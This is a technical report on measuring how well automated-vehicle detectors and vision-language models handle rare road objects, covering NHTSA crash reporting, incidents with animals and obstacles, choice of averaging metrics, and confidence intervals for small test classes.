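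|---|---|---|
| Detector A (many strollers, few carts) | 80% | 30% |
| Detector B (few strollers, many carts) | 45% | 60% |

Rarity lowers the score by 80 − 45 = 35 points for strollers and 60 − 30 = 30 for carts, an average of 32.5. The design compares each object only with itself, which controls for the possibility that carts are harder to see than strollers. Repeating the test at several distances and in different light could show whether rarity does more harm when an object is small or the image is poor. Researchers would need more than two kinds of object, and several training runs of each detector, before trusting the average.

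Few researchers can retrain a large VLM in this way. They can instead insert many different objects, common and rare, at the same points in the same scenes, scale them to the same number of pixels, and estimate each object's frequency from captions. A regression then separates the factors:

log odds of finding the object = a + b · log(frequency) + c · log(pixels) + d · lighting + differences between objects and between scenes

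If b stays clearly above zero with size and lighting in the equation, frequency matters in its own right. The test needs many different objects, because thirty objects in 100 scenes give 3,000 images but only 30 values of frequency. Scaling objects to the same size can also cause problems, since a deer as large in the picture as a lorry at the same distance would itself look strange. It may be better to let sizes vary naturally and choose objects whose size ranges overlap.

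Each scene should also appear without any inserted object, to identify models that always report one. Researchers should ask the model for an open-ended description of the scene before asking about the object by name. If the model is open, a probe at the last layer could show whether a missed object was never encoded or was encoded but left out of the answer. The Waymo test by Mohan and colleagues already provides most of the material, and lacks only ordinary cars and pedestrians in the same positions as the inserted objects.

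## Incidents with animals, debris and unusual obstacles on public roads

In the United States, the main public record of collisions involving automated vehicles is the crash reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. NHTSA's Standing General Order has required these reports since 2021 and covers two kinds of system. An automated driving system (ADS) does all the driving, at least in certain conditions. Robotaxis and their prototypes have an ADS, even if a safety driver is on board. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed while a human driver stays responsible.

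### What the reports record about the object

Each report is a form with fixed fields and a free-text narrative. The field "Crash With" gives the kind of object the vehicle hit. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), which describes the form in use until June 2025, lists 16 possible values for this field. Eight are kinds of motor vehicle. A duck and a horse are both coded as "Animal". The list has no value for debris, so for a mattress, which is not a fixed object, a company would probably choose "Other, see Narrative".

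NHTSA's crash report form has no field for whether the vehicle's system detected the object, what class it assigned or when it began to brake. That makes the written narrative important, but NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies can ask to keep it confidential. Some narratives mention braking, but few give more detail than that. Companies must also report before they have verified the facts, and they have no duty to investigate afterwards.

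### Which collisions need not be reported

The current version of the order, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. It defines a crash as a physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. It lists vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists as examples of road users, but not animals. The order covers a crash only if the system was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the impact and the end of the crash.

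| Result of the crash | ADS | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital | report | report |
| A vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | report | report |
| An airbag deploys | report | report |
| A vehicle needs towing | report | no report |
| Property damage above $1,000 | report | no report |
| Less damage, but no other vehicle took part or the ADS vehicle did the striking | report | no report |
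| Less damage, and another vehicle struck the ADS vehicle | no report | no report |

Only people count as vulnerable road users, so hitting a dog does not by itself trigger a report for a Level 2 car. In May 2026 a deer ran in front of a Waymo robotaxi in Burlingame, California, and the collision damaged the car. Waymo had to report it because a vehicle was towed, according to the copy of the report on Platform Aeronaut, a website that tracks robotaxis. The manufacturer of a Level 2 car would not have had to report the same collision if no airbag deployed and no one went to hospital.

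For an ADS, the $1,000 threshold rarely matters in incidents with animals and debris, because there is usually no second vehicle. The incident is a crash if it causes any damage or injury that counts under the definition. A robotaxi that drives over a flat cardboard box without causing damage has not had a crash. Pets are generally property in US law, and Waymo reports injured cats and dogs. It is less clear whether an injury to a wild duck counts.

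Some crashes caused by an object appear under another heading. If a robotaxi brakes hard for a harmless plastic bag and the car behind hits the robotaxi, the "Crash With" field will probably read "Passenger Car". A search of that field for objects would then miss the crash.

The reporting rules have also changed. According to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), a request to extend the reporting for three years, the previous version required companies to report all ADS crashes. A drop in reported minor collisions after June 2025 could come from the new rules rather than better perception.

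### Counts of collisions with animals and objects

Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, analysed reports of crashes between July 2021 and June 2025. After removing duplicates, he counted 1,437 crashes of cars and other light vehicles with an automated driving system (ADS) engaged in the 30 seconds before impact. In 144 of them, about a tenth, the vehicle hit something ahead of it other than a moving vehicle.

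| Object struck | No safety driver | Safety driver, ADS driving at impact | Safety driver, ADS not driving at impact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary object or other | 88 | 14 | 9 | 111 |
| Pedestrian or animal | 15 | 4 | 2 | 21 |
| Parked vehicle | 3 | 3 | 6 | 12 |

Pedestrians and animals share a row, so these counts do not separate the most familiar road users from some of the rarest. Debris has no row of its own either and would be counted among the 111 stationary and other objects, along with poles and the like.

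The number of crashes involving animals could be higher than the 21 in the second row. In a June 2024 report from Arizona, also on Platform Aeronaut, an animal that looked like a cat ran across in front of a Waymo and made contact with the rear of its left side. This may not count as a forward impact, and Wiacek's separate group of 71 "other" crashes could include such cases. Researchers could get a better figure by counting the reports coded "Animal" in NHTSA's public files, if they merged multiple reports of the same crash.

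Most of the 1,437 crashes have little to do with recognising objects. Rear-end collisions are the largest group, at 31 per cent, and in 97 per cent of these another vehicle ran into the one with the ADS. The automated vehicle was stationary in about 60 per cent of all crashes with the ADS engaged.

### Cats, dogs and a duck

In spring 2026 a resident of the Mueller neighbourhood in Austin, Texas, wrote on Facebook that a self-driving car had run over and killed a duck near the local lake. The car belonged to Avride, which tests automated vehicles in the city. *Self-Driving Car Runs Down Mother Duck Taking Care of Her Eggs* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the witness told others the car "didn't slow down or hesitate at all". Avride confirmed that the car was in autonomous mode with a safety operator behind the wheel, according to The Machine Record's *Mueller resident says an Avride self-driving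 car ran over and killed*. The company replayed the scene several times in simulation and stopped driving on certain streets around the lake.

Avride promised "specific technological solutions" in a statement quoted in FOX 7 Austin's *Mueller residents upset after self-driving car runs over, kills duck*, but didn't explain the failure. The car has several lidars, radars and cameras. Based on the public facts, it could have failed to detect the duck, misclassified it or made a wrong planning decision.

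If the system did miss the duck, the reason may have been the duck's small size rather than its rarity. In the simulated images that Theodoridis and colleagues used, a pedestrian 30 metres away is 92 pixels tall. A duck 40 centimetres tall would measure about 20 pixels at the same distance. The safety operator apparently did not stop for the duck either, so the case doesn't show that a human driver would have avoided it.

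A Waymo robotaxi killed a well-known shop cat in San Francisco in 2025. Waymo stated that the car had stopped to pick up passengers and that the cat went under it as it pulled away, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Carro autônomo atropela e mata pato em parque no Texas*. If so, the system would have had to see the cat approach, remember it once it was out of view, and wait. Recognising the cat, as in an image test, would not have been enough to avoid it.

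A Waymo car also hit a dog in San Francisco that year. Landymore mentions the collision only in passing and does not establish whether the car detected the dog. A slightly more detailed crash report, on Platform Aeronaut, describes another collision, in which a small dog ran out from between two parked cars. The Waymo braked heavily, but a front tyre touched the dog as the car was stopping. The braking suggests that the system detected something in its path, though not that it recognised a dog. Recognising the dog might not have prevented the collision, because the car had so little warning.

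The most telling report is of a Waymo that hit a dog lying motionless in its lane in Phoenix at 9:50 p.m. in December 2024. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* gives the car's speed as 30 miles per hour. According to the narrative, no parked car hid the dog. It was low and still, much like a mattress in the road. The narrative does not mention braking, street lighting or other traffic. The lighting or the traffic could explain why the car neither stopped nor went round.

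In a September 2025 report from Austin, an animal, apparently a cat, came out from behind a parked vehicle on a narrow street at 11:34 p.m. Platform Aeronaut summarizes this incident and the Phoenix one in the same way, giving the time, direction of travel and contact. Both would receive the code "Animal", although only the Phoenix dog was clearly in the lane before the car arrived.

### Bollards, poles and chains

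In August 2026 a passenger filmed a Tesla robotaxi in Austin driving through a row of flexible plastic posts. The posts closed off a kerb extension, which juts into the street and is not for traffic. Potter writes in *Tesla Robotaxi Pushes Through Austin Bollards* that the video shows the car turning towards the posts, stopping, creeping forward, pausing and then pushing through. Nobody was hurt.

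The car stopped at the posts, so it probably detected them. It may then have driven through them because the software correctly identified them as flexible and judged that hitting them would do little harm, ignoring that they closed the area. The software may instead have misidentified the posts, or the car may have had no other way out. TechRadar's *Tesla's Robotaxi gets caught crashing through bollards* notes that no safety operator was on board and that it is unclear whether a remote operator approved the manoeuvre. TechRadar suspects that the map was at fault rather than the sensors, because the posts had been there since at least February 2024.

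These posts are ordinary street equipment, so the incident is weak evidence about anomalous objects, but it does show that finding an object is not enough.

Recalls can be more informative than crash reports because the company has to describe the defect. A software recall usually means an update. In June 2024 Waymo recalled the software of 672 vehicles after an empty vehicle hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. Waymo said the software had given the pole a low "damage score" and that its map lacked a hard edge between the pole and the driving surface. The system had thus registered the pole but underestimated the damage from hitting it. A benchmark that scores boxes and class labels would not reveal this error, because the system neither missed the pole nor, strictly, misnamed it.

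In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software of 1,212 vehicles over collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. Waymo knew of 16 such collisions, none of which caused injuries, and had updated the software by the end of 2024. A chain across a driveway covers few pixels and returns few lidar points, so missed detections are a plausible cause. But a system could also detect a chain and misjudge it, as happened with the pole.

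Gates and poles are common in cities but may be rare in a vehicle's path, because most recordings show poles beside the road and gates that are open or off to one side. A count of labelled poles in the training data would not reveal this.

### The hydrant in New Orleans

Shortly before midnight one night in September 2026, a Waymo test vehicle was driving along a damaged street in New Orleans, with debris at both kerbs and parked cars on one side. The vehicle moved left in autonomous mode to get past the debris. The test driver then took over and continued towards the left-hand kerb, where the vehicle hit a traffic cone and a fire hydrant. The driver went to hospital with what Waymo describes as alleged minor injuries. The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents, reproduces the federal report.

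A person was driving when the vehicle hit the hydrant, and the narrative describes no contact with the debris. Waymo had to report the crash because the ADS had been engaged shortly before it and someone went to hospital. The register's headline describes a crash between "a Waymo autonomous vehicle" and a fixed object, and a researcher who searched the narratives for "debris" might count it as a failure to handle debris.

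The automated system may still have contributed to the crash. The driver may have taken over because the vehicle was moving too far left, or for an unrelated reason. The narrative does not include the reason, so without the vehicle's logs, the crash cannot be counted for or against the system.

In Wiacek's analysis, the ADS was not driving at the moment of impact in 17 of the 144 forward impacts (12 per cent). In ten of these, the safety driver had deliberately switched it off. Counting failures to recognise objects therefore requires checking these cases individually.

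### What operators disclose about vision-language models

None of the incidents above is evidence about VLMs. Avride lists the sensors on its cars, but its statements about the duck do not identify the models that interpret the sensor data. Accounts of the Tesla incident describe a camera-based system but do not establish whether a VLM was involved. Waymo's crash narratives record only whether the ADS was engaged.

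In December 2025, Waymo described a VLM meant to interpret rare and complicated scenes from camera images. The VLM was trained with the help of Google's Gemini models and is one component of the larger model behind Waymo's driving system. Waymo gave the example of a burning vehicle on the road. Other components may find free space to drive past it, while the VLM can signal that the car should take another route.

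This statement describes the design and gives no error rates for animals or debris. It also doesn't show what the VLM contributed in any particular collision. A car with a VLM may still hit a dog because the lidar detector missed it, the planner braked too late, or the car could not have stopped in time. Likewise, a robotaxi stopping for a deer does not confirm that VLMs recognise deer, since lidar alone could have located an obstacle in the lane.

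### Why incidents do not give a failure rate

A documented collision proves that a failure can happen on a real street and shows its consequence. The collision with a pole in Phoenix shows that a deployed system could give too little weight to a solid object. Estimating how often such failures happen also requires knowing how many poles, dogs or mattresses the vehicles encountered and handled well.

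Distance driven is a poor substitute. Suppose two fleets each drive ten million miles:

| | Animals in the vehicle's path | Collisions | Collisions per million miles | Collisions per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet A, near a forest | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| Fleet B, city centre | 50 | 2 | 0.2 | 4% |

Fleet A looks worse per mile but is eight times less likely to hit an animal it encounters. These numbers are invented, because operators do not have to publish encounters or even mileage. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), notes that the lack of required mileage reporting makes it hard to compare automated vehicles with human drivers, although Waymo releases its driverless mileage voluntarily.

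According to Potter, Tesla claims more than 380,000 miles without human supervision and has filed 22 ADS crash reports. These figures cannot be combined into a crash rate for rides with or without a safety monitor, because the reports can cover both kinds of ride while the mileage covers only unsupervised ones. Dividing the miles by the reports gives roughly one crash every 17,000 miles, a figure that can be more misleading than having none.

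Collisions with small animals are also hard to compare between driverless cars and human drivers. Waymo compares its cars with human benchmarks for crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags, which are serious enough to leave records for both. Most collisions with cats and ducks do neither. A person who runs over a duck seldom files a report, whereas a robotaxi that does so may appear on the evening news. To compare the two fairly, researchers would have to record human drivers with the same cameras on the same streets, and count the animals that each group avoided as well as those it hit.

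## Which categories to report and how to average them

With a labelled test set, researchers can count the objects a system handled well, which they can't do with crash reports. They still have to decide how to sort these objects into classes and how to combine the results. Either decision can change a score by more than switching to a better model would.

### The micro average and the macro average

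Suppose a test set contains 1,000 objects in four classes.

| Class | Objects | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars and pedestrians | 900 | 864 | 96% |
| Cyclists | 80 | 72 | 90% |
| Debris | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| Animals | 5 | 1 | 20% |

The micro average gives every object the same weight. If class c has n(c) objects and the model finds f(c) of them, then

micro = Σ f(c) / Σ n(c) = 943 / 1,000 = 94.3%

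The macro average gives every class the same weight. With C classes,

macro = (1/C) · Σ [f(c) / n(c)] = (96 + 90 + 40 + 20) / 4 = 61.5%

Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, explains macro recall as the chance that the model gets an object right when we pick a class at random and then pick a random object from that class. For the micro average, we pick from all 1,000 objects at once, so nine times out of ten the object is a car or a pedestrian.

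If the model misses the last animal too, the micro average falls by 0.1 points to 94.2 per cent and the macro average falls by 5 points to 56.5 per cent. Each object has a weight of 1/Σ n(c) in the micro average and 1/(C · n(c)) in the macro average. For an animal, these weights are 1/1,000 and 1/20. An animal therefore affects the macro average as much as 180 cars or pedestrians.

### The case for each average, and its fault

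If the test set has the same mix of objects as the streets where the vehicle will operate, the micro average of 94.3 per cent is the share of objects the model can be expected to find there. But a model that missed every animal and every piece of debris would still score 93.6 per cent.

A detector's overall score can rise while its results on rare classes get worse. The usual mean AP is a macro average of AP over the classes. In *Evaluating Large-Vocabulary Object Detectors*, Dave, Dollár and colleagues (2021) add a micro version called pooled AP, which ranks the detections of all classes in one list and computes a single precision-recall curve. They tested it on LVIS, whose everyday photographs have labels for more than a thousand classes. When they adjusted a detector's confidence scores to match how often it was right on the training images, pooled AP rose from 27.8 to 29.5 overall but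 fell from 16.1 to 13.1 for the rare classes.

The macro average exposes such losses, and macro recall doesn't depend on how many cars the recording vehicles happened to pass. But a handful of objects can swing a macro average. Macro AP also doesn't measure whether confidence scores are comparable across classes, because it ranks each class separately. Suppose a detector finds all cars with a confidence of 0.9 and all animals with a confidence of 0.3, and makes no false detections. AP is perfect for both classes, yet a vehicle that discarded every detection below 0.5 would miss all the animals.

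Developers can also raise mean AP without improving the detector. LVIS normally scores at most 300 boxes per image. Dave and colleagues instead kept only the 10,000 most confident boxes of each class across the whole test set. This removed many confident boxes for frequent classes and made room for low-confidence boxes for rare classes. Mean AP rose from 22.6 to 23.8, and AP for rare classes rose from 12.6 to 15.5. They recommend limiting the number of boxes per class instead of per image. With that change, the gain from the best new training method they tested shrank from 2.4 points to 0.8. Road benchmarks are probably less vulnerable, because raising the limit made almost no difference on COCO, which has 80 classes.

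"Macro F1" needs a definition wherever it appears, because *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) found two formulas under that name. One averages the F1 scores of the classes. The other averages precision and recall separately over the classes, then computes F1 from the two averages. Suppose a model finds a fifth of the animals with no false reports, and finds all the debris, but only a fifth of its debris reports are correct. F1 is 0.33 for each class, so the first formula gives 0.33. Precision and recall each average 0.60 over the two classes, so the second gives 0.60. The paper recommends the first formula, because the second can score models far too highly when they strongly favour some classes.

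### Frequency groups and the worst class

Many benchmarks report separate averages for frequent and rare classes. *LVIS* (Gupta, Dollár and Girshick, 2019) labels a class rare if it appears in 1 to 10 training images, common if it appears in 11 to 100, and frequent if it appears in more than 100, so "common" is the middle group. The current version of LVIS has 337 rare, 461 common and 405 frequent classes, according to *MosaicFusion* (2023).

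Averaging scores over a group of rare classes shows how well a model handles them without relying on the score for any one class. Dave and colleagues report that a rare class has only 3.6 objects on average in LVIS's validation images, compared with 569 for a frequent class. Gupta and colleagues consider AP for a single rare class unstable, so their evaluation server returns no per-class scores. Even the group average is noisy. When they trained the same detector five times, the standard deviation was 0.80 points for the rare group and 0.07 for the frequent one. The problem is worse in driving datasets, because averaging over a "few" group of six classes removes much less random variation than averaging over a group of 337.

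Group names also mean different things in different datasets. nuScenes groups classes by the number of boxes rather than images, and its "few" group includes strollers, which have 1,072 boxes, according to the *data card nuScenes*. By LVIS's rule, strollers would almost certainly count as frequent, although those boxes show only 63 different strollers. A results table should therefore give the number of distinct training objects next to the group name.

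Du and Wu (2023) object in *No One Left Behind* that a group average can hide a class on which the model fails completely. In the nuScenes results, for example, late fusion of camera and lidar averages 29.2 on the "few" group, which includes both strollers at 45.4 and debris at 11.4. Du and Wu also found that classes with few examples don't always have lower recall than the others.

Du and Wu suggest reporting the lowest recall of any class. They compared methods on a set of small images in 100 classes, some with a hundred times as many training examples as others. The best method had a mean accuracy of 51.2 per cent, against 42.2 for one of the weaker methods, but its lowest class recall was only 5 per cent, against 3. They then retrained the best method's final layer to favour weak classes and combined it with the original. This raised the lowest recall to 15 per cent but lowered the mean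 to 49.8, so a developer who looked only at the mean would have rejected the change.

They also use the harmonic mean of the class recalls, which gives low values more influence:

harmonic mean = C / Σ [1 / R(c)]

In the example with 1,000 objects, the harmonic mean is 4 / (1/0.96 + 1/0.90 + 1/0.40 + 1/0.20), or 41.4 per cent. If the model misses the last animal, the mean drops to zero.

The worst-class score suits Du and Wu's test, which has 100 pictures per class. When classes are tiny, the score mostly reflects chance. If a model has a true recall of 80 per cent for each of ten classes, and the test contains five objects of each, there is a 45 per cent chance that the model finds at most two of the five in at least one class, giving a worst-class score of 40 per cent or less. A worst-class score is useful only if researchers name the class, report how many objects it contains, and exclude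 classes below a minimum size set before the test.

### How the class list changes the score

The table applies different class lists to the same 1,000 objects. The model finds exactly the same ones each time.

| Class list | Micro average | Macro average |
|---|---|---|
| The four original classes | 94.3% | 61.5% |
| Cars and pedestrians as separate classes, each with 96% recall | 94.3% | 68.4% |
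| Debris and animals merged into "other" | 94.3% | 73.7% |
| Debris deleted | 95.1% | 68.7% |
| Animals divided into four dogs (one found) and one moose (missed) | 94.3% | 50.2% |

The macro average ranges from 50.2 to 73.7 per cent although the model's output doesn't change. Researchers can raise the score by dividing the easy classes and merging the hard ones. They may also do this by accident, since a driving dataset naturally has separate classes for cars, vans and buses but only one for animals.

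Merging classes can also raise the micro average if the model confuses those classes with each other. In nuScenes' merged pedestrian class, for example, reporting a child as an adult no longer counts as an error.

The recall of a catch-all "other" class depends on which objects are in it. In the example, recall is 7 out of 20, or 35 per cent. Adding 20 dustbins, all of which the model finds, would raise it to 67.5 per cent even though the model finds no more animals.

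Researchers often delete a class for a good reason, such as an unclear label ("debris" in OODBench). Gupta and colleagues removed about 18 per cent of LVIS's classes after the first rounds of labelling, largely because the objects in them didn't look enough alike. Removing such classes makes a test on everyday photographs fairer, but in road scenes it also removes some of the most important hazards, such as debris, which is hard to recognise partly because it has no common appearance. If a class is too vague to name, researchers can still test whether the model detects the objects, and accept any name for them.

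LVIS also handles overlapping names, by allowing several labels per object and scoring each class only on images that annotators have checked for that class. For example, a toy deer is both a toy and a deer, and a prediction of "deer" is wrong only if the annotators recorded just "toy". In road scenes, a child could count in one row for children and in another for all pedestrians. The macro average should then use only one of these levels, so that the child isn't counted twice.

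### Grouping objects by what the driver must do

Splitting "animal" into species would make the classes still smaller, and species isn't always the distinction that matters. A moose can kill the people in a car, while a dog is mainly a danger if the car swerves to avoid it. The class "debris" is even less informative. A recall of 40 per cent could mean that the model found six boulders and missed nine plastic bags, or that it found six bags and missed nine boulders.

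Researchers could therefore give each object a second label for the response it calls for.

| Response | Examples |
|---|---|
| Avoid, even by braking very hard | child, moose, boulder |
| Brake, but don't swerve into traffic | dog, mattress |
| Drive on, perhaps more slowly | plastic bag, leaves |
| Follow directions or make way | police officer, ambulance |

These groups don't follow the usual class tree. Hierarchical AP treats police officers and other adults as closely related, but an officer can direct a vehicle through a red light. A mattress and a plastic bag may both be classed as debris, but they fall into different groups here.

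The main argument against such groups is that the right response depends on the situation as well as the object. A driver can easily stop for a dog on an empty street at 20 kilometres per hour, but stopping on a motorway with a lorry close behind may be worse than hitting the dog. Annotators would disagree about such cases, and their labels would depend on a moral judgement about how much risk to people is acceptable to save a dog. Common objects can also still dominate a group, because a group for everything a vehicle must avoid would consist mostly of ordinary pedestrians. If recall in that group is low, developers still need the object names to know which examples to collect.

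These objections rule out replacing the names, but annotators could also record properties that they can see or estimate, such as whether an object is taller than a car's ground clearance, looks heavy, can move by itself or gives directions. Annotators would agree on these properties more often than on the correct manoeuvre, and a developer could use the properties to build response groups for a particular speed and road. VOLA's vulnerability ranks already do part of this by separating animals from light obstacles.

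### Why AP, yes-or-no accuracy and grades need separate columns

Comparing results from different tests can produce a misleading ranking. GPT-4o reached 58.9 per cent accuracy on the hardest nuScenes questions in OODBench, GPT-4V scored 53.2 on CODA-LM's "other" objects, and the best combination of camera and lidar detectors reached an AP of 29.2 on the rarest nuScenes classes. If these figures were listed in one column, the two VLMs would appear far better than the detectors at recognising unusual objects.

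The three scales start at different points. Guessing scores 50 on OODBench, so GPT-4o is only 9 points above guessing. CODA-LM's scale starts at 10. Guessing has no fixed AP, but its AP is close to zero when there are few real objects and many possible false reports.

The scores would not be comparable even if they were rescaled so that guessing counts as zero, because the tasks differ. OODBench and CODA-LM point the model to the object, while a detector has to find it. CODA-LM also gives marks for explaining why the object matters, and detectors don't produce explanations.

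The models can share a table if they are all tested on the same objects and the table reports recall. For example, for each of 200 animals, researchers would record whether the detector drew a box around it, whether the VLM mentioned it without being asked about it, and whether the VLM answered "yes" when asked about it. Each of these three columns would then report a share of the same 200 animals, and false alarms would need separate columns.

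### Comparing classes at the same size and distance

AP is a poor way to compare classes even within one test, because it depends on how many objects each class has. Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai (2012), in *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors*, show why with the formula for precision. For a class with N objects, a recall of R and F false reports,

precision = R · N / (R · N + F)

Suppose a detector finds half of all adults and half of all children, with 50 false reports for each class. If the test set contains 1,000 adults and 20 children, precision is 500/550, or 91 per cent, for adults and 10/60, or 17 per cent, for children. Hoiem and colleagues calculate precision as if every class had the same number of objects, N. With N = 200, precision is 100/150, or 67 per cent, for both classes.

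This correction can reverse the ranking of two classes. On a 2007 set of photographs with 4,528 people and 244 cows, one of the detectors tested had an AP of 0.410 for people and 0.214 for cows. After normalisation, it scored 0.214 for people and 0.311 for cows. Part of the gap between cars and strollers on nuScenes may have the same cause, since the validation scenes contain thousands of cars but very few strollers. Normalised precision helps to explain why a class scores badly, but ordinary precision still shows how far to trust a detection on the road, where a vehicle encounters few strollers and would have to react to every false detection.

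Other test settings also affect AP. Gupta and colleagues found that it fell by about 2 points on COCO when they raised the number of images without the object from 50 to 5,000 per class. Smoothing the precision-recall curve can favour classes with few examples. *One Metric to Measure them All* (2020) reports that it added up to 6.2 points to the AP of toasters, the smallest class in its test. In nuScenes, the maximum distance at which objects are scored differs between classes. The d3d library lists the official limits as 50 metres for cars, 40 for pedestrians and 30 for traffic cones, so missing a car at 45 metres lowers recall but missing a cone there does not.

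Once the limits are equal, object size is the largest remaining difference. Hoiem and colleagues found that it was the best single predictor of a detector's performance. Researchers can control for it by comparing recall among objects of similar height in the image, as in this invented example.

| Height in the picture | Cars found | Animals found |
|---|---|---|
| Over 50 pixels | 784 of 800 (98%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
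| 50 pixels or less | 140 of 200 (70%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| All | 924 of 1,000 (92.4%) | 58 of 100 (58%) |

The overall gap in recall between cars and animals is 34.4 points, but most of the animals are small and most of the cars are large. If the small and large size bands count equally, recall is 84 per cent for cars and 70 per cent for animals, a gap of 14 points. The gap is 10.4 points with the cars' mix of sizes and 17.6 with the animals' mix, so a table should show recall for each size band.

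The size bands have to be absolute. Hoiem and colleagues define theirs within each class, so "extra-small" means the smallest tenth of that class. This works for studying one class at a time, but an extra-small lorry may cover more of the image than an extra-large cat.

Matching by distance should be a separate comparison from matching by size. A dog 20 metres away is smaller in the picture than a car at the same distance, so matching on both size and distance would leave almost no pairs. Matching by size shows whether animals are harder to recognise than cars that cover as many pixels, while matching by distance shows whether the model finds them in time to brake. The compared objects should also be similarly visible, though the effect of visibility can vary between classes. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that detectors lose less accuracy on partly hidden bicycles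 and chairs, because these are often partly hidden in the training images too.

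## Sample size, the cost of errors and what a results table should contain

Splitting results by class, size and distance leaves few objects in each table cell, and a percentage based on few objects can be far from the model's true recall. In the example with 1,000 objects, the model found 1 animal in 5. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95 per cent confidence interval for its recall runs from about 0.5 to 72 per cent. For debris, where the model found 6 pieces in 15, the interval runs from about 16 to 68 per cent. This lies entirely inside the interval for animals, so the test doesn't show which class the model handles worse. For the 900 cars and pedestrians, the interval is less than 3 percentage points wide.

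### What five animals can show

A method for 95 per cent intervals should capture the true value in at least 95 of 100 repeated tests. The ends of the exact interval are the most extreme recalls that still fit the result. A model with a true recall of 0.5 per cent would find at least one of five animals only 2.5 per cent of the time. A model with a true recall of 72 per cent would find at most one of them only 2.5 per cent of the time. For x objects found out of n, *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) gives the limits as

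lower = B(0.025; x, n − x + 1), upper = B(0.975; x + 1, n − x)

where B(q; a, b) is the q-th quantile of a beta distribution with parameters a and b.

A test on only five animals can show that a model's recall is poor, but it can't confirm that it is good. If a developer requires a recall of 90 per cent, a model that finds one of the five fails, because the upper limit of its confidence interval is only 72 per cent. If the model had found all five, the interval would run from 48 to 100 per cent, so its true recall could still be below 90 per cent.

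If a model finds one of five animals, the textbook formula, recall plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives an interval of −15 to 55 per cent. If it finds all five, the interval has zero width. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested this formula, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), on simulated results. Even with 100 questions, the formula's 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 per cent of the time.

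They prefer the Wilson interval, as does *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026). This interval in effect adds about two imaginary hits and two imaginary misses to the data. For one hit among five animals, it runs from 4 to 62 per cent. That is narrower than the exact interval, which tends to be wider than necessary.

Researchers can calculate how many objects they need before they record any data. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) gives sample sizes for text classifiers, and the same arithmetic applies to any yes-or-no result. Measuring a recall of about 90 per cent to within 5 points takes 145 objects of the class, and measuring it to within 10 points takes 40. If recall is nearer 70 per cent, the numbers rise to 320 and 78. The nuScenes validation scenes contain 3 animals and 8 strollers,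 far fewer than any of these numbers.

### The rule of three

A model that finds every animal in a test may still miss some on the road. If its true miss rate is p and the n animals are independent of one another, it has a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ of missing none. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

If a model misses nothing in n trials, its miss rate is below about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. To show that a model misses fewer than 1 per cent of animals, researchers need to test it on 299 animals with no misses, or 473 with one miss.

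The rule applies to each subgroup separately, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for age groups in drug trials. For example, detecting 300 animals in daylight does not establish an upper limit on a model's miss rate at night.

Safety targets for whole vehicles can require far more data. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) estimates from traffic recorded on German highways that a vehicle needs a perception error rate below 1 in 100,000 to average a million hours between collisions. By the rule of three, demonstrating such a rate directly would take about 300,000 independent trials without an error, well beyond the size of any collection of animal encounters.

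### Forty frames of one dog

The rule of three counts independent trials. As with the nuScenes strollers, 40 boxes of the same dog on the same street are not independent. Anglin gives a formula for how much information such data contain:

effective number = n / [1 + ρ(B − 1)]

Here n is the number of boxes, B the number of boxes per dog, and ρ a correlation that is 0 if results for the same dog are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. Suppose a test has ten dogs with 40 boxes each, and the model finds 80 per cent of the boxes. If ρ is 0.5, the 400 boxes give about as much information as 20 independent ones, and the Wilson interval widens from 76–84 per cent to 58–92 per cent. Anglin's further correction for having only ten dogs widens it to about 55–93 per cent. The effective sample size of COOOL's 40,000 animal labels is reduced in the same way, since they come from about 200 videos.

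Researchers can also let the data show how much the results vary, by resampling whole scenes (a bootstrap by scene):

1. Draw 150 scenes at random from the 150 in the test, putting each one back after it is drawn, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all frames of each drawn scene together.
3. Calculate recall for this set.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval.

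*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) applies this method to the nuScenes validation scenes to test programs that predict whether a planned path will lead to a collision. One program, a simple rule that checks the planned path against the predicted positions of other road users, had an average precision of 36.6. The interval was wide, from 23.6 to 55.6, even though the test had 6,019 frames.

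Resampling is unreliable for the rarest classes. If three of the 150 scenes contain an animal, about 5 per cent of the resampled sets contain none. If the model found all three animals, the remaining sets all give a recall of 100 per cent, so the interval has no width. In Anglin's simulations with about 30 items per group, intervals from resampled groups contained the true value less than 90 per cent of the time when there were fewer than 20 groups. Adding an artificial group with one hit and one miss improves the intervals, but it is simpler to record one result per animal and use the exact interval.

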